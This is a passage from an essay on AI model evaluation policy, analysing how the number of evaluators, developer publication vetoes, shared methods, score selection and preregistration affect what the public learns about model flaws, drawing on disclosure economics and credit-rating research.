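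The main difficulty is that most of this system doesn't exist. It needs a law, an oversight body, a fund administrator, an arbitrator and certified evaluators, while leading developers release a new model about every two months. Chowdhury's own company, Humane Intelligence, might benefit from the fund.

The companies that signed the White House accord could try a simpler version now by paying into a joint trust that appoints their auditors. Meta did something similar for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the content Meta removes or leaves up. It put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years, and board members have contracts with the trust, not with Meta. But Meta still decides whether to add more money, so the board depends on the company it reviews to keep operating.

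## What changes when few or many evaluators publish

Most of these laws and proposals would give a developer one auditor at a time. In their open letter of September 2026, evaluators asked for several at each company, but extra evaluators inform the public only if more of their findings are published. Nine organisations tested GPT-5, for example, but they are known to have published only two reports of their own.

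Four simple calculations, each done for one, three and nine evaluators, show what the number of evaluators can and can't change. The probabilities are invented, so the patterns matter more than the figures.

### Many testers, one decision

Suppose an AI model has a serious flaw and each evaluator independently has a 30% chance of finding it. If evaluators always publish what they find, the public learns of the flaw unless all of them miss it. With three evaluators, the chance that all miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34, so the public has about a 0.66 chance of learning of it.

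Evaluators don't always publish, though. If each of n evaluators finds the flaw with probability p and independently publishes with probability q, the public learns of it with probability

1 − (1 − pq)^n

If the developer instead makes a single yes-or-no decision that covers all the evaluators, the probability is

q × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

The table uses p = 0.3, and q = 0.5 in the second and third rows.

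| Who decides on publication | 1 evaluator | 3 evaluators | 9 evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because evaluators always publish | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Each evaluator, independently | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| The developer, once for all of them | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

The last row cannot rise above 0.5, even with a thousand evaluators. Nine evaluators who need one developer's permission to publish inform the public about as well as four who decide for themselves. The developer still gets the full benefit of all nine, because it learns of the flaw with probability 0.96 whether or not it lets them publish.

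Real contracts usually fall between the second and third rows, since a developer can approve one report and redact another. The calculation may make developers look better than they should because it gives every flaw the same chance of publication. If a developer blocks only reports of the worst flaws, the public won't hear about those flaws no matter how many evaluators there are.

### Does competition bring out the truth?

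Evaluators and developers choose what to reveal and can anticipate what others will reveal, so publication isn't really random. Economists have studied this kind of disclosure extensively, and they find that competition brings out more information only in some cases.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional belief that competing parties will together reveal everything relevant, and found that whether this holds depends on the audience. If the audience is sophisticated and knows what each party wants, a single party may be enough. If the audience is naive or poorly informed, competition is generally not enough, although it can help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

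One of their results is that everything comes out if, for every possible truth, someone can prove it and wants it known. A developer wants its good results known, while the critics who want the bad ones known rarely have access to the evidence. Evaluators with access have reasons to stay on good terms with the developer. Often, then, everyone who has seen the bad results has something to lose by publishing them, and adding more evaluators with the same worries doesn't change that.

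Competition can even reduce what people learn. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example in which two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work, so without test results they buy nothing.

| | Company B stays silent | Company B publishes |
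|---|---|---|
| Company A stays silent | Each sells to 25% of customers | A sells to 40%, B to 20% |
| Company A publishes | A sells to 20%, B to 40% | Each sells to 34% |

Each company does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both published. Patients therefore learn nothing when the companies compete, whereas companies that coordinated their tests would disclose everything. This changes if each company can also test the other's drug, because each would then willingly publish what it found about its rival's drug.

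Gentzkow and Kamenica derive a general condition from this. Suppose each party can add to what the others have revealed and reach, by itself, any higher level of information that all of them could reach together. Then cooperating parties never reveal more than competing ones, whatever the parties want. If the condition fails, competition makes the public worse informed for some preferences of the parties.

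AI evaluation mostly fails the condition that each evaluator can match what the others could reveal. Only METR has employee-like access at Anthropic, so no other evaluator can match what METR could reveal about the company. Rival developers can test each other's released models, but not the ones they use internally. Public benchmarks come much closer to meeting the condition, because anyone with an account and enough money can run the same questions on any released model. Where the condition fails, competition between evaluators isn't guaranteed to help, though it doesn't necessarily hide anything.

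The theory also has three simplifying assumptions that evaluators would recognise as unrealistic:

- **Testing is free.** When it isn't, evaluators may leave the work to each other. If three of them notice the same odd behaviour and each would need three weeks to confirm it, all three may hope that someone else will.
- **Everyone publishes at once.** When parties take turns, one may keep quiet about something it would like people to know, because speaking would prompt others to reveal more. A developer could hold back a good result for fear of an evaluator's reply.
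- **Nobody can drown out anyone else.** A reader with an hour to spare may never reach the one worrying result in nine long reports.

Other work is more encouraging. A companion paper, *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016), lets every party run any test it likes and see its own results in private, and finds that more competition tends to reveal more information. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) similarly finds that rivals who reveal information about their own proposals to win over the same person each reveal more as their number grows, and approach full disclosure as it becomes infinite. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021), two competing senders who took turns revealed more in total than one sender did alone.

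In Thordal-Le Quement's model, someone pays to consult experts one after another without knowing which of them are biased. Having more experts available can leave that person worse off, because biased experts have a motive to imitate honest ones so that the person won't seek another opinion. A developer's reassuring summary might similarly deter a journalist from calling the evaluators.

### Nine evaluators that are not really nine

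The first calculation also treats each evaluator's chance of success as independent of everyone else's, but evaluators who use the same methods will tend to miss the same flaws.

Suppose that no evaluator's methods can detect half of all serious flaws, and that each evaluator has a 0.6 probability of finding any of the others. A single evaluator still finds 30% of flaws overall. But three evaluators together find 47%, compared with 66% if each had an independent 30% chance of finding any flaw, and nine find 50% instead of 96%. This shared blind spot limits public knowledge as much as the developer's single decision did, even if everyone publishes everything. A tenth evaluator with an unfamiliar method would add more new findings than the previous six combined.

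In joint testing by government institutes, a long list of participants can hide how few tests were run. In a 2025 multilingual exercise, Singapore ran all the tests for ten languages on its own platform and wrote both the guide for human raters and the scoring tool, according to Adan and colleagues. Neither Canada nor Kenya is recorded as running a model in any of the network's three published exercises. In the exercise on AI agents, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. When several institutes depend on one scoring tool, its mistakes appear in everyone's results, so agreement between the institutes is weak evidence that the results are right.

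Evaluators may also share donors. If nine evaluators depend on three donors, and each donor's three grantees tend to publish or hold back together, there are effectively only three decisions about publication. With the original figures, the public would learn of the flaw with probability 0.70, compared with 0.77 when all nine decide separately and 0.48 when the developer decides for everyone. Shared donors therefore reduce disclosure, but less than a shared veto does, as long as there are several donors and they don't all dislike the same findings.

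Developers can also fund evaluations of their own models. Adan and colleagues report that free credits from OpenAI helped support tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models on Uhura, a benchmark that the African research community Masakhane designed. There is no sign that this affected the scores, but an evaluator that relies on such credits can't be sure it will be able to test the next model.

A shortage of experts is harder to fix with money. Few people can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and a new evaluator may just hire them from an old one. Suppose one large evaluator employs enough experts to find the flaw with probability 0.66. Splitting it into three, each with a 0.30 chance, doesn't change the combined chance of discovery and only makes publication more likely. If each organisation publishes half of what it finds, the public's chance of learning about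 the flaw rises from 0.33 to 0.39. Splitting the same experts among nine organisations raises it to only 0.40.

Even that small gain could disappear, because every new evaluator has to negotiate a contract, secure its computers and learn the developer's systems before it tests anything. If a shortage of experts is the main constraint, a few well-staffed evaluators with firm publication rights are probably better than many small ones.

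### The average score and the best score

Evaluators often measure the same thing and get different results, so the public needs to know which results it is seeing. Suppose each evaluator's score for a model's safety is the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and no evaluator is biased. If all of them publish, readers can average the scores, and the errors partly cancel out. If the developer releases only the most favourable score, that score will overstate the model's safety on average, because it is likely to have an error in the model's favour.

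| | 1 evaluator | 3 evaluators | 9 evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error of the average of all scores | 1 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Average inflation of the most favourable score | 0 | 0.85 | 1.49 |

If one unit in the table represents 5 points on a 100-point test and the true score is 70, the average of nine scores will usually be within 2 or 3 points of 70, while the best of the nine will average about 77. If only the best score were published, readers would get the wrong impression even though every evaluator was honest and the score was actually measured.

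Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) described this practice for credit ratings in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*. In their theory, a company selling a bond obtains several ratings and publishes only the best. For simple bonds the agencies mostly agree, so the company gains little by shopping around. For complicated bonds the ratings differ more, and published ratings become too high even though each agency is right on average. More agencies make the problem worse because the company has more ratings to choose from.

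By that reasoning, advanced AI models are close to ideal for shopping for favorable results. METR published all of its estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, but a developer able to choose among such figures could have supported almost any account of the model's abilities. It could do this with a single evaluator by choosing among that evaluator's tests.

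Shared methods can make the average less accurate, but they also reduce what a developer gains by choosing the best score. If half of the variance in the scores comes from an error that all nine evaluators share, averaging reduces the typical error only to 0.75, not 0.33. The best score is inflated by 1.05 instead of 1.49, because the scores differ less from one another.

Readers can correct for selection if they know how many scores there were. Someone who knows that a developer picked the best of nine scores can subtract 1.49, which typically leaves an error of about 0.60. That error is larger than if all nine scores were averaged, but smaller than for a single score. A reader who thinks there was only one evaluator will subtract nothing. When a developer doesn't disclose who its testers were or how many it had, as Google didn't for Gemini 2.5 Pro, readers can't make this correction, whether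 or not the developer selected scores.

### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

Credit ratings have the same basic conflict of interest as paid AI evaluation, since the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating, and investors who rely on the rating pay nothing. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the business, but then a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

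Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries in which Fitch grew at different rates. Where Fitch's share rose, Moody's and S&P's ratings also rose and became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one estimate, companies with "speculative" ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with safer "investment grade" ratings when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

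Becker and Milbourn think this probably wasn't ratings shopping, although it looks like it. Moody's and S&P rated more than 99.95% of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated, so companies were not hiding the older agencies' opinions. The individual bonds that Fitch rated also tended to have lower ratings from the other two, which is the opposite of the pattern across industries.

They suggest reputation may explain this. Accurate ratings protect an agency's future business, but the agency has less to protect if a new competitor makes that business less profitable. Investors are also slow to notice poor ratings because few companies default, and those that do may take years to do so. AI evaluators who warn about catastrophes have an even weaker check on their accuracy, because even a model capable of causing a catastrophe usually doesn't cause one.

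Later research casts doubt on the whole finding. Bae, Kang and Wang (*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, 2015) re-examined Fitch's growth, controlled for hidden differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. Becker and Milbourn had tried to account for such differences by predicting Fitch's growth from its 1995 market share, so the disagreement is about method, and an outsider can't easily tell who is right.

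The evidence from government bond ratings is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of ratings from 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business. The number of agencies may therefore matter less than which agencies they are and how much pressure regulators put on them.

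The comparison between credit rating and AI evaluation is imperfect, since METR, for example, has no fees to lose to a more lenient competitor. But shopping for a favorable evaluation should be easier in AI than in corporate bonds. Moody's and S&P rate nearly every large company's bonds, while an AI developer can choose its evaluators and, under many contracts, keep disappointing results unpublished.

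### What silence reveals

Readers can sometimes learn from the absence of a report. Suppose one in five AI models has a serious problem, and a test reliably detects it. The evaluator publishes 90% of clean results but only 30% of bad ones, because the developer is more likely to object to a bad result.

Out of 1,000 tests, 200 find a serious problem, and the evaluator stays silent about 140 of them. The other 800 are clean, and it stays silent about 80. So when readers know that a test took place and see no report, the chance of a serious problem is

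140 / (140 + 80) = 64%

Silence has more than tripled the original 20%. If readers always reasoned like this, developers would have a strong motive to release clean results. Economists call the extreme case unravelling. If everyone knows that a developer holds a score between 0 and 100 and could prove it at no cost, readers might first assume that a silent developer has an average score of 50, so any developer with more than 50 would publish. Readers would then assume that the silent ones average 25, so those above 25 would publish, and so on until only the lowest scores remained secret. A sophisticated audience can use this reasoning to work out what is being withheld even when there is no competition, as Milgrom and Roberts found.

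AI evaluation doesn't unravel this way, mainly because readers often don't know that there was a test. If they think there was a 50% chance of one, silence raises the probability of a serious problem only from 20% to 28%. If they think the chance was 10%, silence raises it only to 21%, so it is almost no evidence of a problem. Even a bare statement that a review took place shifts the probability by more than 40 percentage points here.

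The chance that silence means a problem also depends on how often evaluators publish clean results. If they publish only half of them, because they are busy or the results are dull, silence after a known test means only a 26% chance of a problem. If nobody may publish anything, as happened to CAISI's assessments in June 2026, silence gives no information about any particular model and the chance stays at 20%. A developer can therefore best hide a bad result by keeping all results confidential, including the good ones.

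Silence should be more alarming when more evaluators test a model. If three evaluators test the same model, decide independently whether to publish, and all stay silent, the chance of a serious problem is 99%. With nine, a serious problem is nearly certain. But if one developer decides for all of them, the chance is 64% whether one evaluator is silent or nine are.

When nine evaluators publish nothing, their silence is much more likely to have a common cause than to result from nine separate decisions, so a reader shouldn't be nearly certain that something is wrong. The evaluators may all have signed the same contract, or the arrangement may never have included separate reports. The second explanation is the most likely one for most of GPT-5's testers.

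### Announcing tests in advance

To prevent both unpublished results and selective reporting, medical researchers enter a clinical trial in a public register before it begins and declare which outcome will decide whether the treatment worked. *Publication bias in the social sciences since 1959* notes that US law requires this for clinical trials. Without this declaration, researchers could measure ten outcomes and report only the one that improved, which is like publishing only the best of nine scores.

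Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large US government-funded trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |

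Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on another heart-related measure. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, nearly half of the trials might have looked successful.

Registration may not explain the whole drop. All the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the figures equally well. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether later trials had compared new drugs with stronger alternatives, but about 60% of the trials in both periods used a placebo. They also considered whether fewer good heart drugs were left to discover, which is harder to rule out. Still, a drop from 57% to 8% is so large that registration probably explains a good part of it.

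Some supporting evidence comes from psychology and neuroscience, where certain journals accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers compared 29 such papers with 57 ordinary ones. They rated the methods and analysis of the 29 papers as considerably more rigorous, and the ideas as no less novel. Papers accepted this way also tend to report fewer positive findings.

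AI developers and evaluators could keep a similar register. Each entry would list the evaluator, the AI model, the purpose of the test, its dates and the main measure, including how the evaluator would treat cheating. Readers could then count the evaluators behind a favourable score and notice when a report was missing. METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report came close to this because METR could disclose the review in advance.

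An entry in the register could reveal that an unreleased model exists, so the entry might have to stay sealed until release. Evaluators also find many of the most important problems by accident, so they must be free to report findings they hadn't planned to look for, as long as they say which ones they had. The more serious problem is that a developer might invite fewer evaluators if every invitation left a public record. As long as testing is voluntary, nobody can say how large that effect would be.

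### One mistake is enough

When more evaluators decide independently whether to publish, dangerous details are more likely to get out, whereas in the cases so far the public has always been better informed. Suppose nine evaluators all know how to get past a model's safeguards, and publishing the method would do more harm than good. Each evaluator has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. One mistake is enough to release the method, so the probability of release would be 0.10 if only one evaluator knew the method, 0.27 with three and 0.61 with all nine.

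Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It can arise even when nobody is selfish or careless. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and the larger the group, the further from the truth that member is likely to be. In their main example, where the action is moderately harmful and people's estimates vary, the chance that someone acts reaches about 50% with only four people.

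The hydrogen bomb is a historical case. In the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and each had kept the secret. Then the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was doing harm.

The figure of 0.61 is probably too high for most AI flaws, because it applies only if all nine evaluators have the dangerous detail. If each has only a 30% chance of finding it, as in the first calculation, and then a 10% chance of misjudging it, the probability that it gets out is 0.03 with one evaluator, 0.09 with three and 0.24 with nine. Sharing the method privately among evaluators, perhaps to check each other's work, would raise the risk back towards 0.61.

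Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the risk. Evaluators could share their reasoning before deciding. They could also become more cautious as the group grows, with each asking what it would mean to be the only one of nine who thought publication was safe. Or they could vote and publish only if a majority approves. The chance of a wrong release then falls from 0.10 with one evaluator to 0.03 with three and to less than 0.001 with nine. Adding evaluators then reduces the risk, provided that their mistakes are independent and all of them accept the result.

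The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If any member of a group can block a report that ought to appear, and each wrongly does so 10% of the time, the report is blocked with probability 0.10, 0.27 or 0.61 for groups of one, three or nine. A joint report that needs approval from several developers would face this problem. METR's Frontier Risk Report avoided it because no single company could stop publication.

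Caution can also do harm, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour their principle, although unilateral acts that went well may be easier to remember. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay written in reply, starts from that concession and argues that acting alone has mostly been beneficial. Contracts and the wish to be invited back already strongly discourage AI evaluators from publishing, so a general rule of deferring to the group could easily suppress findings that people need.

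The objection is much weaker if a vote or a shared reviewer decides only whether to release dangerous methods, and each evaluator can still publish its findings. In the early 2000s, after two papers raised fears about biological weapons, a group of scientific journals took a similar approach. They agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse and to seek outside advice before publishing it.
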